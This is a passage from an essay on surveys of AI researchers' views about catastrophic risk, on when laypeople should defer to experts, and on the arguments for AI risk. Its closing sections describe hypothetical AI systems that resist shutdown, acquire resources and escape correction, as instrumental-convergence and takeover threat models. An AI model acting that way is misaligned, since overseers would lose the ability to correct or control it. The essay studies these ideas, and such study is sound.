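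"When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?" defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) much more demandingly than Bostrom's survey had, requiring machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This partly explains why the combined forecast didn't give HLMI an even chance until about 2061. The question about consequences was nearly the same as Bostrom's, with "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" as the worst option. The median probability was 5% for that outcome and 20% for "extremely good". Although respondents were optimistic on the whole, nearly half wanted society to give more priority to research on reducing AI's risks, and only about one in nine wanted less.

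Individual forecasts varied widely. The blogger behind Slate Star Codex noted that several respondents were practically certain of human-level AI by 2035, while others gave it a 20% chance or less by 2100. Forecasts depended more on where respondents came from than on how eminent they were. Respondents with first degrees from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, compared with 74 years for those with first degrees from North America. Officials in Washington who asked the researchers around them would probably have heard later dates than the profession as a whole gave.

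They would also have heard that researchers generally agreed with one another. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), a fuller account of the same survey, reports that more than half of the respondents asked about it thought they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would come. Their forecasts were so far apart that many of them must have been wrong about how much they disagreed. This may explain the sentence in the JASON report about "most computer scientists", since a scientist can in good faith mistake the opinion of his close colleagues for that of the field.

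Walsh suspected that Bostrom's sample had leaned towards enthusiasts. In early 2017 he asked 200 authors from AI conferences and 101 robotics experts when they expected HLMI, using Bostrom's easier definition. The AI authors' median date for an even chance was 2061 and the roboticists' was 2065, about two decades later than Bostrom's figure. Readers of a news website, whom Walsh polled for comparison, said 2039. Walsh's suspicion was right, and an official who wanted to defend "at least decades" in 2020 could have cited him. But he did not ask about catastrophe. The researchers most inclined to think the danger exaggerated ran two surveys in these years, and neither included a question that could have supported that view.

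The figure most helpful to skeptics, a median estimate of 2% for the chance of an extremely bad outcome, came from a survey run by people on the other side of the debate. For *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) surveyed authors from the same two conferences in the autumn of 2019, and gave some of them a corrected questionnaire the following March. Respondents gave an even chance that human-level machine intelligence, defined as machines that can do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median paid worker, would arrive by 2060. The paper didn't appear until June 2022, so for most of the period nobody outside the project could have relied on it.

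AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), still the most quoted of these surveys, came two months later. It went to about 4,271 conference authors, of whom 738 replied, some only in part. The median probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome was again 5%, and the mean was 14%. A quarter of the respondents put it at zero, 48% put it at 10% or more, a risk high enough to close any airport, and the other 27% fell in between. This split looks a lot like the one in the second group of eleven researchers. By then, 69% wanted safety research to get more priority.

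AI Impacts also asked small random groups about extinction directly, to find out what respondents had meant by "extremely bad". One group gave a median chance of 5% that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Another gave a median of 10% for the narrower possibility that this would happen because humans couldn't control AI. The narrower outcome can't be more likely than the broader one, but different people answered the two questions, so no individual was necessarily inconsistent. The difference between 5% and 10% deserves little weight.

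A survey of researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language and would soon produce ChatGPT, came out the same month. Julian Michael, a researcher in the field, and his colleagues asked whether decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Most respondents declined to call such a disaster plausible, but about 36% did. That figure doesn't translate into a probability of extinction, because "plausibly" is vague and a nuclear war might leave many survivors.

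| Survey | Asked | Published | Replies (response rate) | Even chance of HLMI | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michie's poll | 1972 | 1973 | 67 (unknown) | Commonest answer: over 50 years away | About half "negligible", most others "substantial" |
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | 2014, in full 2016 | 170 (31%) | 2040 | Mean 18%; most-cited authors 8% |
| Etzioni's survey | March 2016 | September 2016 | 80 (41%) | Not asked; 92.5% put superintelligence over 25 years away or never | Not asked |
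| Grace and colleagues | May–June 2016 | 2017 | 352 (21%) | About 2061 | Median 5% |
| Walsh | January–February 2017 | 2017 | 301 experts (not given) | 2061 (AI), 2065 (robotics) | Not asked |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2019–20 | June 2022 | 524 (20%) | 2060 | Median 2% |
| AI Impacts | June–August 2022 | August 2022 | 738 (17%) | 2059 | Median 5%, mean 14% |
| Language researchers | May–June 2022 | August 2022 | 327 (about 5%) | Not asked | 36% thought a disaster on the scale of nuclear war plausible |

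In October 2016, the surveys available to an official were those by Michie, Bostrom and Etzioni. Two of them covered danger, and neither found agreement that it was negligible. By mid-2020 there was also a median estimate of 5% from several hundred machine learning researchers, and by the end of 2022 there was direct evidence of how widely these researchers disagreed. No survey available at any of these dates showed nearly all AI researchers dismissing the risk.

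### Whether the surveys could have missed a consensus

Skeptics have many complaints about these surveys, and most are fair. But when a survey finds disagreement, its flaws are evidence of agreement only if they could make a united profession look divided.

Low response is the most obvious possible source of bias, because people who think a subject is silly tend to ignore surveys about it. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had criticized AI's claims since the 1960s, told Müller and Bostrom that their questionnaire was biased and a waste of time. They then pressed 28 of the people who hadn't answered and got three more replies. The two from most-cited authors gave earlier dates than that group's average, but two replies are too few to show whether low response skewed the results.

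Suppose that everyone who ignored AI Impacts' 2022 survey invitation would have put the risk at zero. Three-quarters of the 17% who replied gave a higher figure. They made up 13% of everyone invited, so the other 87% would have agreed on zero. The low response rate could therefore just about have hidden something like a consensus, but only if some 3,500 people who didn't reply all agreed while those who did reply disagreed widely, which is very hard to believe of any profession.

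A hidden majority is far more plausible. If 55% of nonrespondents would have answered zero, so would half of everyone invited. Nonrespondents would have to be more than twice as likely as respondents to answer zero, which is possible. The case for a skeptical majority is even stronger if 2% counts as negligible, because half of the respondents to Zhang and colleagues' survey gave 2% or less. JASON's claim about "most computer scientists" may therefore have been true for some version of the question, though the surveys neither confirm it nor rule it out.

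The researchers who didn't answer were also more distinguished. Grace and colleagues compared a random sample of them with the respondents and described the differences as small, but the difference in citations wasn't. Those who didn't answer had about 65% more citations on average, and two and a half more years in the field. If eminent researchers were more dismissive, the survey would have overstated the concern. Among those who answered, though, neither citations nor seniority predicted the date they gave for HLMI, and the most-cited authors in Bostrom's survey were slightly more worried than the ordinary members of the Greek association.

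Small samples matter less than critics suppose. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 559 people answered the main question about consequences in 2022. Chance alone could move the share who gave a 10% or higher probability of an extremely bad outcome, which was 48%, by about four points either way. Only 149 and 162 people answered the two extinction questions, and Bostrom's group of eminent authors had only 29 members, so the medians and means from those groups could be well off. But only a quarter of respondents to the main question put the probability at zero, and sampling error could not account for the gap between a quarter and nearly everyone.

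Wording is a more serious problem. In 2016 AI Impacts asked some people directly about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and asked others first about a list of occupations, such as truck driver and surgeon. The first group gave a median chance of 10% that machines would take over all tasks within 20 years. The second gave 0.01% for all occupations, a thousand times less, though the two events are nearly the same. Estimates of extinction risk may be just as sensitive to wording. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of almost a million, depending on how the researchers asked. People who first saw the odds of some very unlikely events gave much lower estimates.

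The wording of the survey questions is a good reason to distrust the exact medians, but nobody has shown that with better wording nearly all AI researchers would have called the risk minute. Asking respondents to divide 100% among five boxes may have led some who thought the risk was minute to put 5% in the last one. That can't explain all the results, however. A quarter of respondents in 2022 entered zero, and the direct questions about extinction, which didn't use this format, produced medians at least as high. Michie offered words instead of numbers and still got a split. Grace and colleagues also found that the researchers who had thought most about the risk tended to give higher figures, whereas one would expect a careless 5% to shrink on reflection.

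Some of these surveys were run or funded by people with a stake in the answers. Müller and Bostrom told the most-cited authors that the results would appear in Bostrom's forthcoming book, and gave its title, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, which strongly hinted at his views. Grace and colleagues had money from organizations concerned about AI risk, including Bostrom's institute, but they took more care to keep the subject out of the invitation and paid people to take part, which should have brought in some who had no interest in the topic. The survey by Zhang and colleagues had similar backers but produced the lowest median of all. The surveyors' stake in the answers was a reason for suspicion, and a good reason for a government to commission its own survey. The White House had the AAAI's cooperation in other matters and could have surveyed its fellows, as Etzioni did, with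 an additional question.

Finally, a third of respondents to the 2016 survey said they had given little or very little thought to when HLMI would arrive. This makes their estimates weaker evidence, whether they predict an early or a late arrival. It also weakens any claim that the profession had a settled opinion, because these respondents had barely considered the question.

### Surveys since 2022

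The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament took place in 2022, but its organizers published the results in 2023, so officials couldn't have used them before then. Specialists and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) spent months estimating the chances of various disasters and trying to change one another's minds. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI specialists' median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI this century was roughly 3%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and the two groups hardly moved closer together during the tournament. The lower number gives skeptics some support, but it came from people who weren't AI researchers, so it can't support the claim that AI researchers dismissed the danger.

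In the autumn of 2023, after ChatGPT and the public statement on extinction, Grace and colleagues repeated their survey with researchers who had published in six journals and conferences, and 2,778 people replied, 15% of those invited. The date by which they forecast a 50% chance of HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047 in a little over a year. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%, while the mean fell from 14% to 9% and the share of respondents who put it at 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%. Researchers expected HLMI much sooner but were, if anything, slightly less worried about it. Governments that had treated a late date as proof of safety were assuming a link between timing and danger that the researchers didn't seem to make.

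The spread of answers didn't narrow much either. The middle half of the answers covered 19 percentage points on the direct question about extinction and 29 on the question about losing control, in both 2022 and 2023. The nearest thing to agreement was that catastrophe is improbable, since only about one respondent in ten gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of 25% or more. An official could fairly report that nearly all AI researchers in 2023 thought such an outcome unlikely, but "unlikely" here covers everything from zero to 24%, and a government would treat a risk of zero very differently from a risk of 24%.

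The newest large study is hard to compare with the others. Saeri and colleagues questioned 272 experts on AI risk in late 2025 over three rounds, letting them revise their answers after seeing one another's. On average, the experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of risk at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic result within five years if governments and companies carried on as usual. But "catastrophic" could mean a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion, and a society can recover from either. The method also encourages answers to converge, so even close agreement among these experts wouldn't prove that the wider profession had come to agree about extinction.

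## When a non-expert should defer, and whether AI researchers met the conditions

An official who hears from astronomers that a comet will miss the Earth should believe them. She can't check the calculation, but she knows that astronomers predict eclipses to the minute, that observatories in rival countries get the same answer, and that predicting a comet's path is the same sort of problem as predicting an eclipse. Officials in 2016 were also listening to distinguished scientists on a subject they couldn't judge. AI researchers disagreed about the danger more than the American reports suggested, but an official might still have had good reason to believe the skeptical ones.

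### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers a layperson who must choose between two experts and has no opinion of his own to go by. Another philosopher, John Hardwig, had called a layperson's trust in experts blind. Goldman replied that someone who doesn't know an expert's reasons can still have grounds for thinking that they are good ones. He listed five places to look:

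1. the arguments each expert gives, and how well each answers the other
2. the number of other experts on each side
3. appraisals by other experts, including degrees and other credentials
4. the experts' interests and biases
5. their track records

To weigh the arguments, an official would have had to engage with the substance of the dispute. But he could have checked how many experts took each side, what their interests and track records were, and how others appraised their expertise, all without forming any view about AI.

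### Counting heads

In 2016, Stephen Smith told the White House on behalf of the AAAI, a professional society, that most AI researchers were skeptical about superintelligence as Bostrom had described it. Sven Koenig, writing for the AI group of another society, the Association for Computing Machinery, thought most experts agreed that superintelligence was decades away and might never come. He complained that the media featured the opinions of "celebrity non-experts". MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) reprints extracts from these and other public responses, though MIRI chose the extracts and had a stake in the matter. The White House gave no source for the "consensus" it reported. It may have relied on letters like these, which were respectable authority for a claim about when superintelligence might arrive.

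How much such numbers should count depends on whether the experts reached their opinions independently. Suppose an official gives a claim a 10% chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 9. An expert then endorses it, and she is three times as likely to endorse a claim of this kind if it is true as if it is false. By Bayes' rule, the official should triple the odds. If five such experts reach the same view independently, he should multiply the odds by 3⁵, or 243, which makes them 27 to 1, a probability of 96%. If four of the five are repeating what the first one said, he should only triple the odds, which gives a probability of 25%.

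Goldman gives the general rule. When experts X and Y both endorse a claim, the odds should go up by

P(X endorses | true) / P(X endorses | false) × P(Y endorses | X endorses, true) / P(Y endorses | X endorses, false).

A blind follower endorses whatever X endorses, so the second fraction is 1 ÷ 1 and Y adds nothing. The same is true of a follower who agrees with X 80% of the time, regardless of whether X is right. Y's agreement adds evidence only if Y is more likely to agree when X is right than when X is wrong. A colleague who would accept 90% of X's true claims and 60% of her false ones multiplies the odds by 1.5. One original expert and four such colleagues, each checking separately, multiply the odds by about 15, which brings the probability to 63%. Most groups of scientists are probably somewhere in this middle range.

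The reassuring documents of 2016 and early 2017 overlapped a good deal. JASON quoted the Stanford panel. Etzioni sat on that panel and surveyed the AAAI's fellows, and the AAAI's president was among those who briefed JASON. An official who read all of the documents was therefore getting fewer independent opinions than there were documents.

The people who warned also repeated one another. A celebrity who became afraid after reading Bostrom's book added little to his argument. But the worry was older than the book. Huw Price, a Cambridge philosopher, reminded the White House that the statistician I. J. Good had raised it decades earlier. Good had guessed that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much as the economist John Maynard Keynes, but added that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the enormous effect might be harmful. In 1972, before Bostrom was born, some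 computer scientists told Donald Michie that the risk of a machine takeover was substantial.

Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, argues that Goldman's rule isn't true in general and that its formal proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. He gives a qualified defence of going by the number of experts on each side. At least one good reason to agree with him is that Goldman's arithmetic treats the first expert's reliability as already known, and a layperson usually doesn't know it. If a hundred engineers accept a colleague's verdict on a bridge without redoing her sums, they add no new measurements, but they know better than an official does whom to trust on bridges. Similarly, a computer scientist who had never thought about superintelligence but trusted the Stanford panel gave officials some reason to trust it too. Coady grants that there is some truth behind Goldman's rule because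 of what economists call information cascades, in which people copy those who chose before them instead of using their own evidence. The agreement of followers is therefore some evidence, but less than the same number of independent judgments would be.

Experts who never copy one another can still share a blind spot. Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, points out that ten identical experts deciding separately are like one expert checking the same evidence ten times. He thinks agreement is more valuable when the experts bring different skills and knowledge. He also disputes a proof by the philosopher Finnur Dellsén that independent groups are always more reliable. The proof assumes that an independent group and a dependent one are equally likely to agree on a truth. If they are instead equally likely to agree on a falsehood, the result reverses.

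*Challenging the majority rule in matters of truth* (Lahno, 2014) shows that a majority can mislead even when all the experts are independent and equally good. Suppose each expert would notice a real danger only 40% of the time, but would raise a false alarm only 5% of the time. A verdict of "danger" then multiplies the odds of danger by 0.40 ÷ 0.05, or 8, and a verdict of "safe" divides them by 0.95 ÷ 0.60, or about 1.6. If three experts answer "safe" and two answer "danger", the odds of danger should go up about sixteenfold, despite the majority. It would take about nine "safe" verdicts to cancel the two alarms. If AI researchers raise false alarms easily, the result would be very different. Nobody had measured either rate for them, so an official who knew that most researchers were skeptical and a sizeable minority weren't could not tell from the headcount which view had the better support.

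### Credentials, interests and track records

The skeptics had excellent credentials. But Goldman describes a credential as a record that established members of a field think someone has mastered its methods and basic facts. A fellowship of the AAAI certifies achievement in AI research, and no institution certified anyone in the consequences of superintelligence. Credentials also couldn't settle much because there were eminent researchers on both sides. Bostrom, a philosopher, was easy to dismiss as an outsider, but Russell wasn't, nor was Ian Goodfellow, a prominent neural network researcher then at OpenAI. Goodfellow told the White House that over the very long term it would be important to build systems aligned with their users' values, and that public funding could help the field start early.

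Interests can distort the opinions of honest people. Goldman cites a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of the studies funded by nonprofits reached unfavorable conclusions, against 5% of those funded by drug companies. He worries even more about biases that a whole discipline shares, because a second opinion from the same discipline won't reveal them.

AI researchers had an interest of this kind. In its letter, the AAAI asked the government not to curtail research because of "false perceptions of threat", and Koenig feared that exaggerated expectations would end in a backlash against the field. The National Science and Technology Council noted that researchers recalled an earlier collapse in enthusiasm and funding, the "AI winter", and stressed the need for sustained investment. But researchers who need money are also tempted to promise too much. In 2016, the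 most convenient belief for a researcher was that AI would soon be extremely useful and never extremely dangerous. That doesn't show that anyone was insincere, and the AAAI also used its letter to call for urgent research on making AI safer.

The people who warned also had interests. Bostrom's institute offered the White House four "shovel ready" research topics. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, asked for more money for several research agendas, including MIRI's. If everyone became convinced that AI could not cause a catastrophe, these organizations would lose much of their purpose. But MIRI advised the government against broad regulation, and Russell was questioning the goal of his own field. His warning deserves extra weight because he had a lot to lose if people took it the wrong way, although an insider who criticizes their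 field also gets plenty of attention.

Selection effects probably matter more than money. Someone who thinks that advanced AI would kill everyone is less likely to make a career of building it, so a poll of AI researchers misses some of the most worried people. MIRI has the opposite bias, because people who think the idea is ridiculous won't apply to work there. An official should therefore give little weight to near-unanimity at MIRI. He should also discount a skeptical majority in an AI laboratory, but by less, since people go into AI for many reasons.

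Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of all, because they let a layperson check an expert without becoming one. In 2000 an ordinary person couldn't tell whether an eclipse would darken Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will know. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must know something that other people don't. Neither side in the AI dispute had a comparable record. General AI didn't exist, so nobody had correctly predicted its arrival, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a study of 95 predictions in which experts' predictions were indistinguishable from everyone else's. The people who warned of a catastrophe had no successful predictions of one to point to either.

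Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, doubts that laypeople can use criteria like Goldman's to decide which experts to trust. Well-prepared debaters can look more expert than real experts. Judging whether scientists depend on one another too much takes detailed knowledge of their field, because all scientists depend on one another to some extent. A biologist who has never studied evolutionary theory closely, for example, still rightly relies on it. People who deny climate change accuse climate scientists of groupthink, and a layperson who already trusts the deniers has no neutral way to find out that the charge is false. Levy concludes that people use the criteria to extend trust they already have, which works only if they trusted the right people at the start.

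This is a serious problem for a voter, but less so for the White House or JASON. JASON's members were scientists who could question their witnesses. Several of the most useful checks also required no expertise, such as whether the Stanford panel had looked beyond 2030, or whether Etzioni's survey had included a question about danger. Levy's point does hold for independence. Without asking researchers, an official couldn't tell whether they were skeptical because they had thought about the risk or because their colleagues were skeptical.

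### Agreement that reflects knowledge

Even real agreement can have causes other than knowledge. In 1956 leading American geneticists put out a consensus statement on atomic radiation that hid major disagreements about safe doses. They feared that physicists would claim the subject for themselves, and they didn't think the public could cope with uncertainty. The philosopher Boaz Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, uses this case to ask when an outsider can infer that researchers agree because they know something. He allows for a few marginal dissenters, and gives three conditions, each of which a consensus can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

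- **Social calibration:** the researchers mean the same thing by the claim and share standards of evidence.
- **Apparent consilience of evidence:** different kinds of evidence all seem to support it, and nobody is ignoring or suppressing evidence against it.
- **Social diversity:** the people who agree differ in background, funding and interests.

Miller needs the condition about evidence because a varied group can still agree on a mistake. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors believed that excess acid caused stomach ulcers. A prominent scientist had apparently refuted the rival theory, that bacteria were responsible. Accepted physiology made it seem that bacteria couldn't live in the stomach, and drug companies were profiting from antacids. These influences were largely unrelated, but they all favored the acid theory. In 1984 Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacteria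 and cured himself with antibiotics to support the bacterial theory.

Varied evidence isn't enough by itself either. Miller imagines that several kinds of studies all find passive smoking harmless, and that the tobacco industry turns out to have supported them all. The evidence still looks varied, but nobody should trust the conclusion.

These tests don't apply to JASON's claim that most computer scientists thought the fears uninformed, because no survey had found a consensus about danger. There was much more agreement with the White House's claim that general AI was at least decades away, so the tests should be applied to that claim.

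AI research does badly on calibration. When officials asked researchers how the government could recognize that general AI was getting closer, they got three kinds of answer. Some researchers suggested looking for systems that could handle broader and messier tasks, such as a robot as good as a person at all routine housework. Others expected AI's separate methods to merge into one. A third group named particular technical problems, above all transfer learning, in which a system applies what it learned from one task to another. Because the researchers didn't agree on what progress would look like, they had no shared standard for judging how far away general AI was.

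The claim does better on evidence. Researchers could point to decades of failed attempts to broaden narrow systems, a history of over-optimism, and the lack of any clear path to general AI. But the National Science and Technology Council itself remarked that recent progress had surprised AI experts, which should have lowered its confidence in their expectations. The claim again does poorly on diversity. Etzioni had polled fellows of a single society, and researchers' predicted dates turned out to depend heavily on where they had studied.

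The worried side would have done no better on Miller's test. Many of its members had read the same few authors, and they relied mainly on argument because there was no superintelligent machine to observe. The White House could reasonably report that most AI researchers expected a long wait, but it had little basis for treating that expectation as knowledge.

### Building, forecasting and judging consequences

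Astronomers deserve trust about comets because they are experts in what the official needs to know. The term "AI expert" covers at least three abilities, and a person can have one without the others: building current systems, forecasting technology, and judging the consequences of systems that don't exist yet.

Anyone could see from AlphaGo's wins that AI researchers could build capable systems. Goldman notes that achievements like this are convincing because, as with the first attempts to land a spacecraft on the moon, there are so many ways to fail that success is unlikely to be luck.

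AI researchers' ability to forecast was much less certain. Grace and colleagues raised this doubt in 2017, citing a long study in which political experts did worse than crude statistical extrapolation. They also saw reasons for hope, because progress in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy has been remarkably regular over long periods, and averaging many people's forecasts usually improves on a single one. In 2022, Zhang and colleagues warned that leading specialists don't necessarily make the best forecasts. Reporting on their 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues wrote that as far as they knew, their respondents had no unusual skill at forecasting, but still ranked them among the people best placed to make an informed guess.

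Superforecasters, by contrast, are good at forecasting but don't know much about AI. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, there is no empirical basis for deciding which kind of expertise should count for more. An official before 2023 could therefore reasonably treat researchers' predicted dates as the best available, provided he allowed that they might be wrong by decades in either direction.

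Knowing how to train neural networks helps in judging the consequences of superintelligence, but one also needs to know how complicated systems fail, how competing companies and governments behave, and what happens when someone tries to get around a safeguard. Andrew Critch of MIRI told the White House that machine learning researchers had too little "security mindset", the habit of searching for ways in which a system might go wrong. He explained that in their field it was often faster to build something and see what happened. Critch was hardly neutral, but the profession's own society, the AAAI, also told the White House that AI could learn much from safety engineering in other fields.

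Nobody had demonstrated the ability to judge these consequences, because nobody had observed a superintelligence. But Goldman allows that someone may be an expert on a question in a weaker sense if he knows the evidence, the arguments and leading thinkers' views of them, even if his own answer is wrong. Bostrom and Russell were experts on catastrophic AI risk in this sense, and so were any skeptics who had studied their arguments closely. Most AI researchers probably weren't, since many had barely thought even about when high-level machine intelligence would arrive.

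### Whether skeptics simply hadn't studied the subject

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed AI experts on how much they know about safety research and whether it affects their beliefs. Field wrote to 1,090 people, most of whom had published machine learning papers, and 111 replied. He asked how familiar they were with terms such as "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Of those who answered, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name.

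The people least familiar with such ideas were also the least concerned. Of those who knew little about "scalable oversight" (supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 41% agreed that we can always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 15% of those who knew the subject fairly well. People who knew about instrumental convergence were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, though the correlation was weak (−0.23) and accounted for only about 5% of the variation in answers. Field suggests that some skepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research more than from disagreement with it.

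The causation could easily run the other way, with people who are already worried choosing to study safety. People who know a lot of astrological terms are probably more likely than average to believe in astrology, but that isn't evidence for astrology. Field's sample may have this problem. About ten of his respondents had made safety research their career, and most of them came from the fellowship programme where he did the study. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave an average of 1.6 to the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, while academics gave it 3.3. These few people may account for a good part of the correlation.

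Field also ran an experiment in which he gave each participant one of four short texts, among them a piece by Russell about the danger and a magazine article that didn't mention general AI. None had a clear effect on people's opinions. If people were skeptical mainly because they hadn't come across the arguments, Russell's piece should have made some difference. But the reading took less than five minutes, and only 87 people continued to the last part of the survey, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Knowing the jargon is an imperfect measure of understanding. About half of the respondents expected advanced AI systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, though most of them didn't know the term "instrumental convergence".

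Officials before 2023 couldn't have read Field's study, and a sample this small wouldn't have settled the question anyway. Both explanations may be partly right. Either way, many skeptics hadn't studied what they were skeptical about, so their opinions deserved less weight than their eminence suggested. But if people read the literature because they are already worried, their worry doesn't show that the literature is right.

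### The case for deferring anyway

Governments hear far more warnings than they can investigate, and every prediction of the end of the world so far has been wrong. They need a quick way to filter out false alarms. Asking the recognized specialists, and dropping the matter if they aren't concerned, is about as good a filter as anyone has found. It will occasionally miss a real danger, but an official who refused to use it would spend most of his time on baseless warnings.

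Governments also had nobody better to defer to. The people warning about AI had no record of successful forecasts, and the White House would have struggled to justify to Congress preferring a philosopher's opinion about AI to the AAAI's. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, urged officials in its response to the White House not to use alarming terms for a risk that nobody could quantify. MIRI, one of the most worried groups, called the resulting recommendations on general AI reasonable, which makes it hard to argue that the White House was ignoring such worries in October 2016.

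This is a strong argument against deferring to Bostrom, but a weak one for deferring to the skeptics. If nobody can forecast next year's rainfall, one forecaster's prediction of drought gives a farmer no reason to plan for it, and most other forecasters' disagreement gives him no reason to rule it out. When no group has shown that it can answer a question, an official who adopts the majority's answer is treating a lack of knowledge as evidence of safety.

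If officials had applied the filter properly, it wouldn't have removed AI from the list either, because Russell and some of the most-cited researchers in Müller and Bostrom's survey were worried. A rule that let through only warnings that a fair number of leading specialists took seriously would have stopped almost every other prophecy of doom in history. A warning that gets through may still be wrong, but officials have to look at the arguments for it and can no longer dismiss it on someone else's authority.

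## The arguments for catastrophic risk and the skeptics' replies

An official could have looked at the arguments about AI in an afternoon. By the end of 2014, several people had set out the case for worry in a few pages of plain English, and well-known skeptics had begun to reply.

### The argument

The case has four premises:

1. People can build general AI, and probably superintelligence after it.
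2. The objectives they give it may not match what they really want.
3. A capable enough system will have reason to resist interference and acquire resources, whatever its objective is.
4. People may discover the mismatch too late to correct it.

None of this requires the system to be conscious or to hate anyone.

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, argued for the second and fourth premises in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Science, 1960). He imagined a bottle factory whose machines aim at maximum production. The owner does not learn that he should have stopped production until six months of unsellable bottles have piled up, and he goes bankrupt. Wiener also imagined a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war by playing a war game. If the game's rules for winning differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points at the cost of the country's survival.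 It may also act faster than people can understand what it is doing, just as a car can hit a wall before the driver reacts.

Wiener disputed the common assumption that a machine could do only what its makers had put into it. He pointed to a checkers program that could beat its own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of practice. He warned people to check that "the purpose put into the machine" was the one they actually wanted.

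In 1965 I. J. Good argued that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would lead to an intelligence explosion, because designing machines is one of those activities and it would surpass them at that too. In a passage reprinted in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, he concluded that such a machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that people who quote him often leave out.

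The third premise comes mainly from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) explains that a robot whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay switched on, because it can't play chess when it is off. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013) adds that the robot would also have a use for more computing power, and for money to buy chess books and hire tutors. Some people at Omohundro's lectures responded to this argument by standing up, red in the face, and screaming, though his nine-year-old nephew followed it easily.

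In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) turned these ideas into two theses, which he developed in his 2014 book. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a superintelligent system's only final goal might be to calculate the decimals of pi. The instrumental convergence thesis extends Omohundro's point from chess to a wide range of final goals. Critics tend to overlook how much Bostrom qualified this second thesis. He limited it to goals that extend into the future, and he noted that a system that lacked easy ways to get resources, or had equally powerful rivals, might not try to get more.

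Russell (2014) combined the second and third premises in *Of myths and moonshine*, a short comment published on the website Edge that November, and gave a mathematical reason for concern. If a system optimizes a function of *n* variables, but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often set the others to extreme values. Suppose the owner of Wiener's factory has 100 workers to divide between making bottles and cleaning up waste. If the objective counts only bottles, the best plan is to have all 100 making bottles and nobody cleaning. The owner can add waste to the objective, but then the system may economize on something else he forgot to mention.

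### Whether general AI is possible, and how far off it is

The most common reply was that the danger was too distant to worry about. Andrew Ng, who led AI research at the Chinese company Baidu, said in 2015 that he didn't worry about killer robots for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist formerly at MIT, wrote in 2014 that nobody needed to worry about malevolent AI for the next few hundred years. *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), a New Yorker profile of Bostrom, remarked that AI systems could barely guide robots to open doors.

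These claims are about timing, and someone can accept all of them along with all four premises. Russell himself expected superintelligence later than most of his colleagues did. Timing does matter for policy, because early work may be wasted if nobody yet knows what the machines will look like. That is a reason to start the work later, but it doesn't suggest that the machines will be safe.

Russell answered Ng's Mars comparison in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, which he adapted from his 2019 book. He argued that nobody was trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas companies were spending huge sums to make AI more capable. He thought a better comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

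The skeptics' confidence about the dates was also hard to justify. John McCarthy, who named the field of artificial intelligence, used to say that human-level AI would take between five and five hundred years. The computer scientist David McAllester, who passed on this remark, agreed that nobody could really predict the date, but reported that most computer science academics dismissed any talk of real success in AI. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* (2015) quotes him among a dozen or so eminent researchers who had taken AI risk seriously. Its author noticed that skeptics in the press kept making two points, that human-level AI was nowhere near and that banning AI research would be idiotic. He agreed with both and believed that the leaders of those worried about AI risk did too.

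The psychologist Steven Pinker objected to the concept of superintelligence itself. In a 2020 debate with Russell, which the Future of Life Institute published, he complained that many discussions would read the same if "magic" replaced "superintelligence". He didn't think squirrels, octopuses and people could be placed on a single scale of intelligence, so he saw no sense in imagining something further along it.

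Russell conceded that there is no single scale of intelligence. Chimpanzees, he said, are better than people at remembering strings of digits, but their fate still depends on us. The argument requires only a machine that is better than people at enough of the skills that bring power, such as planning, inventing and persuading. Pinker's stronger objection was that even a brilliant machine would have to learn about the world by experiment, at the speed the physical world allows. This counts against the fastest versions of Good's intelligence explosion, but not against the rest of the argument.

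### Whether its objectives would match ours

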